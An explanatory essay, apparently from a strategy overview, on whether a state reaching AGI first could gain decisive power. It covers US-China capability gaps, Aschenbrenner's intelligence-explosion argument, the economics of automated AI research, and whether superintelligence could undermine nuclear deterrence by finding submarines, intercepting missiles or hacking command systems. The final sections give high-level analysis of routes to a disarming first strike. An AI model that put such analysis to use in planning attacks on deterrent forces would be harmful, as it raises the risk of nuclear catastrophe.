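# Government strategies for reaching AGI before rival states, and what being first would be worth

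## What a lead in AI means, and who holds it now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Researchers disagree about exactly where to set that threshold, but some legislators and security planners, many of them American, want their own state to reach AGI before its rivals do. They are most concerned about superintelligence and the lasting power over other states that might come with it. Superintelligence, the step after AGI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

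A country's lead in AI is how far its best AI is ahead of another country's, and analysts usually express it as the number of months the follower needs to match that AI. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Training and running them takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. A model consists of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run (open-weight models), while others keep them private and sell access (closed models).

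Government planners hope to win, or fear losing, what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A state with better drones or faster economic growth has only an ordinary advantage, which its rivals can live with.

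### The race argument

The argument for racing has five premises:

1. AGI is near.
2. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems take over the work of improving AI (the "intelligence explosion").
3. Superintelligence gives the state that has it decisive power over the others.
4. It matters greatly which state holds that power.
5. A rival is racing for it too.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises, which the cases that follow test. If AGI does not lead to superintelligence, it may resemble electricity, in that a country that gets it second loses money but not its independence. If no rival is racing, the leader can take its time. The claim about decisive power also depends on the state being able to control what it has built.

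A planner can act on the argument without being sure of any premise. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should put about 33% on all five being true. That is too low to predict permanent subordination, but most defence ministries would act on a one-in-three chance of it.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead divides AGI into levels. A system at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI, matches or slightly beats an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. At the next, "competent" AGI, it matches the median skilled adult. The paper classed the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI, so a kind of AGI already existed then by its definition, but not by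 OpenAI's.

The dispute continues because AI models' abilities are uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, records that a Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model tested on reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for humans. These scores will soon be out of date, but someone will still have to choose which tasks to count when judging whether a system can do "most cognitive tasks".

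The choice of AGI definition matters less to the race argument than it seems to, because the argument's second premise depends on AI that can do AI research. A system might be able to do that before it meets a broad definition of AGI, or it might meet the definition and still be a poor researcher.

### How far China is behind

The United States leads on nearly every measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a Capabilities Index. Epoch finds that the United States has produced every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

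The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and put the lag at about eight months. Its method comes from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then plots ability against release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was level with that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

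By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 scored 90%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is the right precaution. A developer choosing what to put in its own launch report does not take it.

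Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched an American model from February 2026, a lag of four months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar numbers in mid-2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low estimate comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific hacking skill. The high estimate comes from simulated networks, where the model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI considers the network evidence weaker because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns against extending the result to other capabilities. By October, Epoch AI's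 *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber. The gap may have widened again, or the change may be due to Epoch's different set of tests.

Russia has no model near the frontier, and none of the eight developers whose scores Stanford HAI charts is Russian.

### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the best-known figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. This gap often moves with the gap between the two countries, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. But Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, and OpenAI and Google have both published open-weight ones. The four-month figure also covers only a few months of 2026, whereas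 Epoch's seven-month average for China goes back to 2023.

Converting scores into months takes another judgement, because models come out at irregular intervals and almost never have identical scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that an analyst must match the follower to the next better frontier model, match it to the next worse one, or compare smooth trend lines fitted to the scores. Epoch's table shows how much this choice can matter. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It is five months behind if matched to Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if matched to GPT-5.

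A lag in months doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That matched an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best American model by then scored 60.

Percentage gaps between model ratings are a poor measure of a lead. Stanford's AI Index reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes are converted into ratings like those used in chess, and the two models scored 1,503 and 1,464. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model about 56% of the time, which is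 a modest but real advantage. The percentage gap depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the same 39-point gap to 1.6%.

CAISI's ratings look similar but measure success at tasks, and they show a large gap. Its DeepSeek evaluation rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800. On that scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so the American model's odds were about 14 times as high. People who vote on everyday answers may not notice a difference that determines whether a long engineering task succeeds. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that Arena rankings partly reflect how well developers have adapted their models to the site.

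Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), based on Arena results that included first place in a test of web-page coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model trailed the best American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 attempts to build a software exploit, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best models did so in about 20. These results were preliminary and covered only a small set of cyber tests. Still, by mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, from third in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China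 closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Estimates of the gap conflicted again in the autumn. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The 3% is weak evidence that China has caught up, because it comes from LiveBench, a benchmark on which the top six models all scored above 81, too close together to measure the distance between them well.

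Harder or unpublished tests generally show a larger American lead. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and found, using data it describes as imperfect, that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects AI criticizes both CAISI and Epoch for running coding tasks without the software tools that developers train their models to use. This could distort the measured gap, though the direction is unclear.

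All of these figures leave out models that nobody outside the developer can test. Epoch's table lists one, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, as "unreleased" and gives it no score. A company that spends months on safety checks before release, or keeps its best system for its own research, has a larger lead than a comparison of public models would show, and a Chinese company could be doing the same. The race argument depends on internal models, because a developer automating AI research would use its best system, released or not.

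### Compute and money

The United States leads China by much more in resources than in models. Epoch's estimates of training compute, several of which it labels speculative, are 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The estimates for Chinese models are lower, at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2. All four models are from 2025, and the estimates cover training runs, not each country's total stock of chips. Private AI investment came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, as crypto.news reported from Stanford's Index. That 23-to-1 ratio leaves out Chinese state spending.

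The lead in compute has produced a much smaller lead in model performance. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek-V3.2, released four months later, scored 146.5 with roughly a sixteenth of the compute. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also finds Chinese developers working close to the frontier despite "significant compute constraints". Following seems to take far less compute than leading, so a state with many times its rival's compute should not expect to be years ahead, at least while the follower can learn from what the leader releases.

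China leads on other measures. It files 69.7% of the world's AI patents and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web (2026), and it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that Americans too readily treat such advantages as a lead in AI itself. Qian writes that extra electricity cannot make up for China's lack of advanced chips and memory, and that the flow of talent still favours the United States: of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

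Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. One seems hard to give, because the value of a lead of any given length depends on how fast AI is improving. OpenAI recently took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which is a better product but far from a decisive strategic advantage. If AI systems start to do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of that length could be worth much more.

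## From the first AGI to superintelligence: Aschenbrenner's argument of 2024

The best-known argument that AI will soon improve much faster is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that April. By his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he had a financial stake in the forecast.

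Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems will take over AI research and that progress will then run about ten times as fast. He concludes that a country a few months ahead at that moment will end up with far more capable AI than its rivals.

### Good, Bostrom and the speed of takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress can slow down even though machines do all the work.

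Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned this into a question about speed. He described a system's rate of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement, and asked how long the "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence would last. If it takes days, the first project will probably finish before any other begins. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy the leader and catch up. If it takes months or a few years, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the front-runner's lead. Aschenbrenner expects a takeoff of about a year, which is why he cares so much about leads of a few months.

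### How Aschenbrenner gets to ten times the speed

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner describes an AI researcher's job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, programming experiments to test them, interpreting the results and starting again. All of this happens on a computer, so AI could automate AI research without robots or laboratories, and before it could do many other jobs.

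He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of specialised chips by 2027. Assuming that people think at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, he calculated that these chips could do the thinking of perhaps 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. A company could also run fewer copies of the AI at a higher speed, for example one million copies at 100 times human speed.

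These automated researchers would look for better algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic progress was already cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three every year, or about 100,000 over a decade. He thinks automated researchers could make a decade of that progress in a year or less. He compares the resulting jump to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. This jump, though, would start from systems as good as expert researchers.

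A tenfold speed-up is modest for a million times as much labour, and Aschenbrenner considered it a conservative guess. He expected it to arrive in stages. In 2026 or 2027, AI that could nearly replace an engineer but had blind spots would speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times. About a year later, systems that could do more than 90% of the research would speed it up at least threefold. The tenfold speed-up would come in 2028 or 2029, once the last human bottlenecks had gone.

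### What a four-month lead becomes

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on rival states, Aschenbrenner writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

Suppose a leader automates AI research and then progresses ten times as fast. A follower four months behind continues at the old rate until it reaches the same point, then automates too. The table gives each side's position in months of progress at the old rate, counted from the point where the leader automated.

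| Months after the leader automates | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The gap grows from four months of ordinary progress to 40, somewhat longer than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, and stops growing when the follower automates. In calendar time, the follower is four months behind throughout. If the lag were seven months, Epoch's average for Chinese models, the gap would reach 70 months of ordinary progress.

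These numbers are probably too high, because only the research speeds up tenfold, not the supply of new chips and data centres. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with at least half of AI progress. If they account for exactly half, and the rest continues at the old pace, AI improves 5.5 times as fast overall, and a four-month lag amounts to 22 months of progress at the old pace.

If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing even after the follower automates its research. It also keeps growing if the follower has fewer chips and only reaches five times the old speed, because the follower then falls behind by another five months of ordinary progress every month. But if progress hits a ceiling, the follower reaches it four months after the leader and the gap closes. A follower that steals the leader's automated researcher would not have to wait to develop its own.

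Some people expect a larger advantage than the table shows. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes the belief that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. That requires research to keep accelerating, not just jump once to a higher speed. The paper also quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. Chinese developers were still only months behind in 2026, but the prediction is about later generations of models.

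### When each improvement pays for the next

Research keeps accelerating only if AI improves faster than further improvements get harder to find. Researchers can measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. If r = 2, doubling all the research done so far makes the software four times as efficient.

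Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling lets the same chips do twice as much research in a month, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and with r = 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings (a 32-fold gain) take 17 months with r = 2, 30 months with r = 1 and 44 months with r = 0.8.

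Aschenbrenner's rough figures imply an r of about 2. He estimates that algorithms improved 100-fold in four years, while the research staff of a leading lab, adjusted for quality, grew perhaps tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues assume about the same rate of algorithmic progress but get an r of about 1, because they count the compute used for experiments as a research input alongside staff. They estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, which over four years is an 81-fold increase in research input, compared with Aschenbrenner's tenfold.

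Both figures are uncertain. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect include 2.5-fold a year for frontier-scale training and tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research input triples every year, those rates imply an r of 0.8 and 2.1. Part of the difference arises because the lower estimate leaves out everything after a model's initial training. Still, the published numbers are compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown.

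Even if progress eventually slows, it could be very fast at first. Aschenbrenner argues that the initial jump in research effort would carry progress a long way before diminishing returns took over, and the formula supports him. Suppose r is 0.8 and automation makes the first doubling ten times as fast as it would be with human researchers. Each later doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so the pace falls back to the human rate only after about 13 doublings, when software is some 10,000 times as efficient. If human researchers triple efficiency every year, the surge lasts about three years, in which they would have achieved a 27-fold gain. A rival that started several months behind would therefore still have reason to worry, even though this was not a true explosion.

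### Experiments need compute

All of this depends on more researchers producing proportionally more research, which they may not do because they need compute for their experiments. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck, since his 100 million automated researchers would have no more compute for experiments than the people they replaced. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

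Aschenbrenner got the best version of the objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why, if extra researchers would speed up progress so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to frontier models while perhaps a thousand people inside the labs do most of the work. Bradbury thinks the academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that good academics number only in the thousands, that most of them have worked on other topics, and that they don't know the labs' methods. He also mentions a rumour, which is thin evidence, that Google DeepMind has far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but isn't making much faster progress.

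His better reply is that automated researchers would only need to use the same compute ten times as efficiently. They could check their code so carefully that experiments worked the first time. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Automated researchers could also test ideas on small models, or learn to predict results without running the experiments. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that these savings would add up to a factor of ten. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate how well research labour can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

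A shortage of compute could also make the new algorithms less useful. Gundlach and others have found that the gains from algorithmic progress have come mostly in large training runs. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues work through, a better algorithm adds nothing until its owner has more compute, and automated research on a fixed stock of chips eventually stalls. That would slow the explosion for everyone, but it would also favour the United States, because a rival that copied its algorithms but had fewer chips would gain less from them.

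### What the AI companies report

Much of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies doing it. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI says the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

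Self-reports like these are hard to trust, because people misjudge how much AI helps them, and an engineer can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. A 2025 METR study found that AI tools made experienced software developers slower. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That is close to what Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026 and 2027, although these workers were not all AI researchers and nobody measured their output. In direct tests, recent models generally beat people who have eight to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely succeed at complex debugging.

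Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether gains of this size could sustain an explosion. They measure capability in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index and use the condition

r × u × 6.5 > 1,

where u is the proportional rise in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. The 6.5 comes from past models, and means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, u has to be more than about 15%. In other words, a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive, or the improvement doesn't pay for the next one.

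The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point, which is a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. At 15% per point, the total gain would have been more than ninefold.

So the loop does not seem to sustain itself yet. The true figure is probably below 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one of the inputs to research. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the return per point has probably been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. With Aschenbrenner's r of 2, it falls to about 8%, so a return of 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the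 near future.

The pace of progress also won't show whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which determines whether each improvement leads to larger or smaller ones in the next development cycle. In this model, self-improvement can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification if the research is productive enough.

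Forecasts differ widely. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes a split between observers who think fully automated AI research is coming and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. A month later, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Experts gave it a 20% chance, and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave it 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those METR collected, because a system might be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

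### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume fast, sustained growth without enough evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the possibility of an explosion seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they list Thorstad's paper among what may be the strongest arguments against it.

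Thorstad points out that good ideas become harder to find, which r already reflects. He also argues that intelligence grows slowly compared with the resources that go into it. Decades of exponential growth in computing power produced only roughly linear gains in abilities such as playing chess, so even an explosion in computing power or research might not produce an explosion in intelligence.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithmic, which weakens the chess example. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same improvement is exponential. Whether AI has improved slowly or quickly therefore depends on the scale, and it is often unclear which scale is more natural.

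Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because a process with many steps is limited by its slowest steps. If training a model involves two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly improves the algorithms that are easy to test and then stalls on the others. They also think AI might become superhuman at coding and mathematics well before it is much better at messier work, which would give the leader something narrower than superintelligence.

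Aschenbrenner accepts that automating 70% of a job leaves the other 30% as the bottleneck. He replies that AI research is a single job that AI could eventually do completely, and that its hardest part would delay the intelligence explosion by only a couple of years. This could be right, but it depends on his expectation that the next generation or two of models will be able to do whatever current models cannot.

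### Ord on how long each cycle takes

When r is greater than 1, the formula for doubling times implies an infinite number of doublings in a finite time. If the first doubling takes six months and each one after that takes 0.71 times as long as the last, all of them fit into about 20 months. That is impossible, so the formula must break down at some point, and how it breaks down affects how large a gap could open between two countries.

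Ord argues that it will probably break down because improvements come in cycles, and each cycle takes time, which he calls the generation time. Redesigning the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. He proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, however small, this cannot happen, no matter how much each cycle adds.

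He finds it plausible that progress will accelerate while automation shortens the cycle, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth once the cycle cannot get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit. This is better for a follower on the same path four months later than endless acceleration would be. The leader's AI stays ahead by a constant factor during the steady phase, and the follower catches up when progress levels off, unless the leader has already used its advantage to prevent that.

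Generation time also determines how many generations of AI a lead is worth. If a new model takes six months to build, a country with a four-month lead is less than one generation ahead. If automation cuts that time to one month, the same lead is worth four generations.

Ord thinks automated research could still be dangerous without a true explosion. A tenfold speed-up alone would fit a decade of progress into every year. He also expects faster progress to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that one side wins everything.

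He warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns to research change later. This is also true of the 15% threshold, though a figure clearly above or below it would still be some evidence. He suggests that governments might get better evidence by requiring frontier AI companies to report their current generation times.

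## From superintelligence to dominance over other states

A state that gets superintelligence first, and manages to control it, still has to turn it into power over other governments. Aschenbrenner expects this to be easy. Amadori and colleagues quote his predictions that armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years, and that the leader's advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence because of AGI.

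*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that covers every lever of power and lasts indefinitely. Winning one war or having one very successful decade would therefore not be enough for dominance. A state with superintelligence might achieve dominance by disarming its rivals, outgrowing them, or gaining a hold over them through hacking, persuasion and the supply of AI.

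### Nuclear weapons as the main obstacle

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on it. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that superintelligence would not take this capability away from a state that maintains it.

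Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy its enemy's cities, so size mattered a great deal. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to stop it from developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

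Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar argument in March 2026 on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy pointed out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet this gives Washington little leverage on the issues Moscow cares about most.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would not. They think superintelligence might provide either, because it would speed up all military innovation, and they compare its sole owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (Cortés also had a smallpox epidemic and tens of thousands of Indigenous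 allies on his side.)

A strategic monopoly requires the leading state to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they launch, stop the order to launch them, or shoot them down in flight.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest to destroy because they are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

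AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state might build what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "transparent ocean". Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites that send out pulses of light could detect a stationary submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found. The radar satellites could also track the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles.

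The defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI. It can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep the real ones close to its own coast, where its forces can protect them. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. On land, the defender can hang netting over roads and build dummy launchers.

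The attacker also has to destroy nearly every target, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and missing even one could be a catastrophe. Suppose a rival has 10 missile submarines and 200 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 12% chance of destroying them all. To have a 90% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since one wrong assumption about decoys could save dozens of launchers at once.

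A state also cannot rehearse such an attack. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to go right and nobody has tried them together. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output showing where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even if the output were right, a leader would have to trust it before ordering the attack.

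Fearon also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining sensor data well enough for a perfect strike may be computationally intractable for any machine. This offers limited protection, because it rules out certainty but not very good guesses. According to Winter-Levy, the United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well for parts of the Cold War, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

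Even an attacker that knows where every weapon is has to act fast, because many nuclear states would consider launching as soon as their sensors detect incoming missiles. Pimpale replies that missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which leaves the defender little time to decide. He also thinks greater accuracy would let the attacker use much smaller warheads and reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might make the attack easier for a leader to order.

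### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence would allow the attacker to miss a few targets. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Today's systems are far less capable. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. An attacker's decoys are usually cheaper than the defender's interceptors.

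Pimpale argues that AI could make intercepting a missile cheaper than building one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which gives the side building missiles the advantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the advantage switches to the side building interceptors.

However, this example assumes that interceptors become 100 times cheaper, whereas Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender would need extra interceptors to allow for decoys and misses.

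Even a factor of ten would be hard to reach by automating office work. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and the other 31–51% on the direct costs of what they sell. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of a tenfold reduction would have to come from production. Some of it could, since components are expensive partly because of the engineering and testing behind them. Pimpale says that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. But a 100-fold reduction probably requires something like Aschenbrenner's robot factories.

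A perfect missile shield still wouldn't stop a nuclear weapon delivered some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. He responds to the possibility that AI could detect all smuggling with "That would really be something," which expresses reasonable doubt but isn't an argument. The dispute depends heavily on what one assumes a superintelligence could do.

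### Disabling command systems

An attacker could try to stop the order to use the weapons instead of destroying them. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and communications links, and some states' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and also the hardest to assess.

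Fearon proposes separating the crucial computers from outside networks much more strictly and using codes printed on paper. States have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the country's leadership.

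An attacker can't test its malware on the real network, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. Still, even a temporary network failure could give the attacker time to hit submarines and launchers. Unlike satellites and interceptors, malware would also be ready to deploy as soon as the leader's AI had written the code.

### Whether the countermeasures would arrive in time

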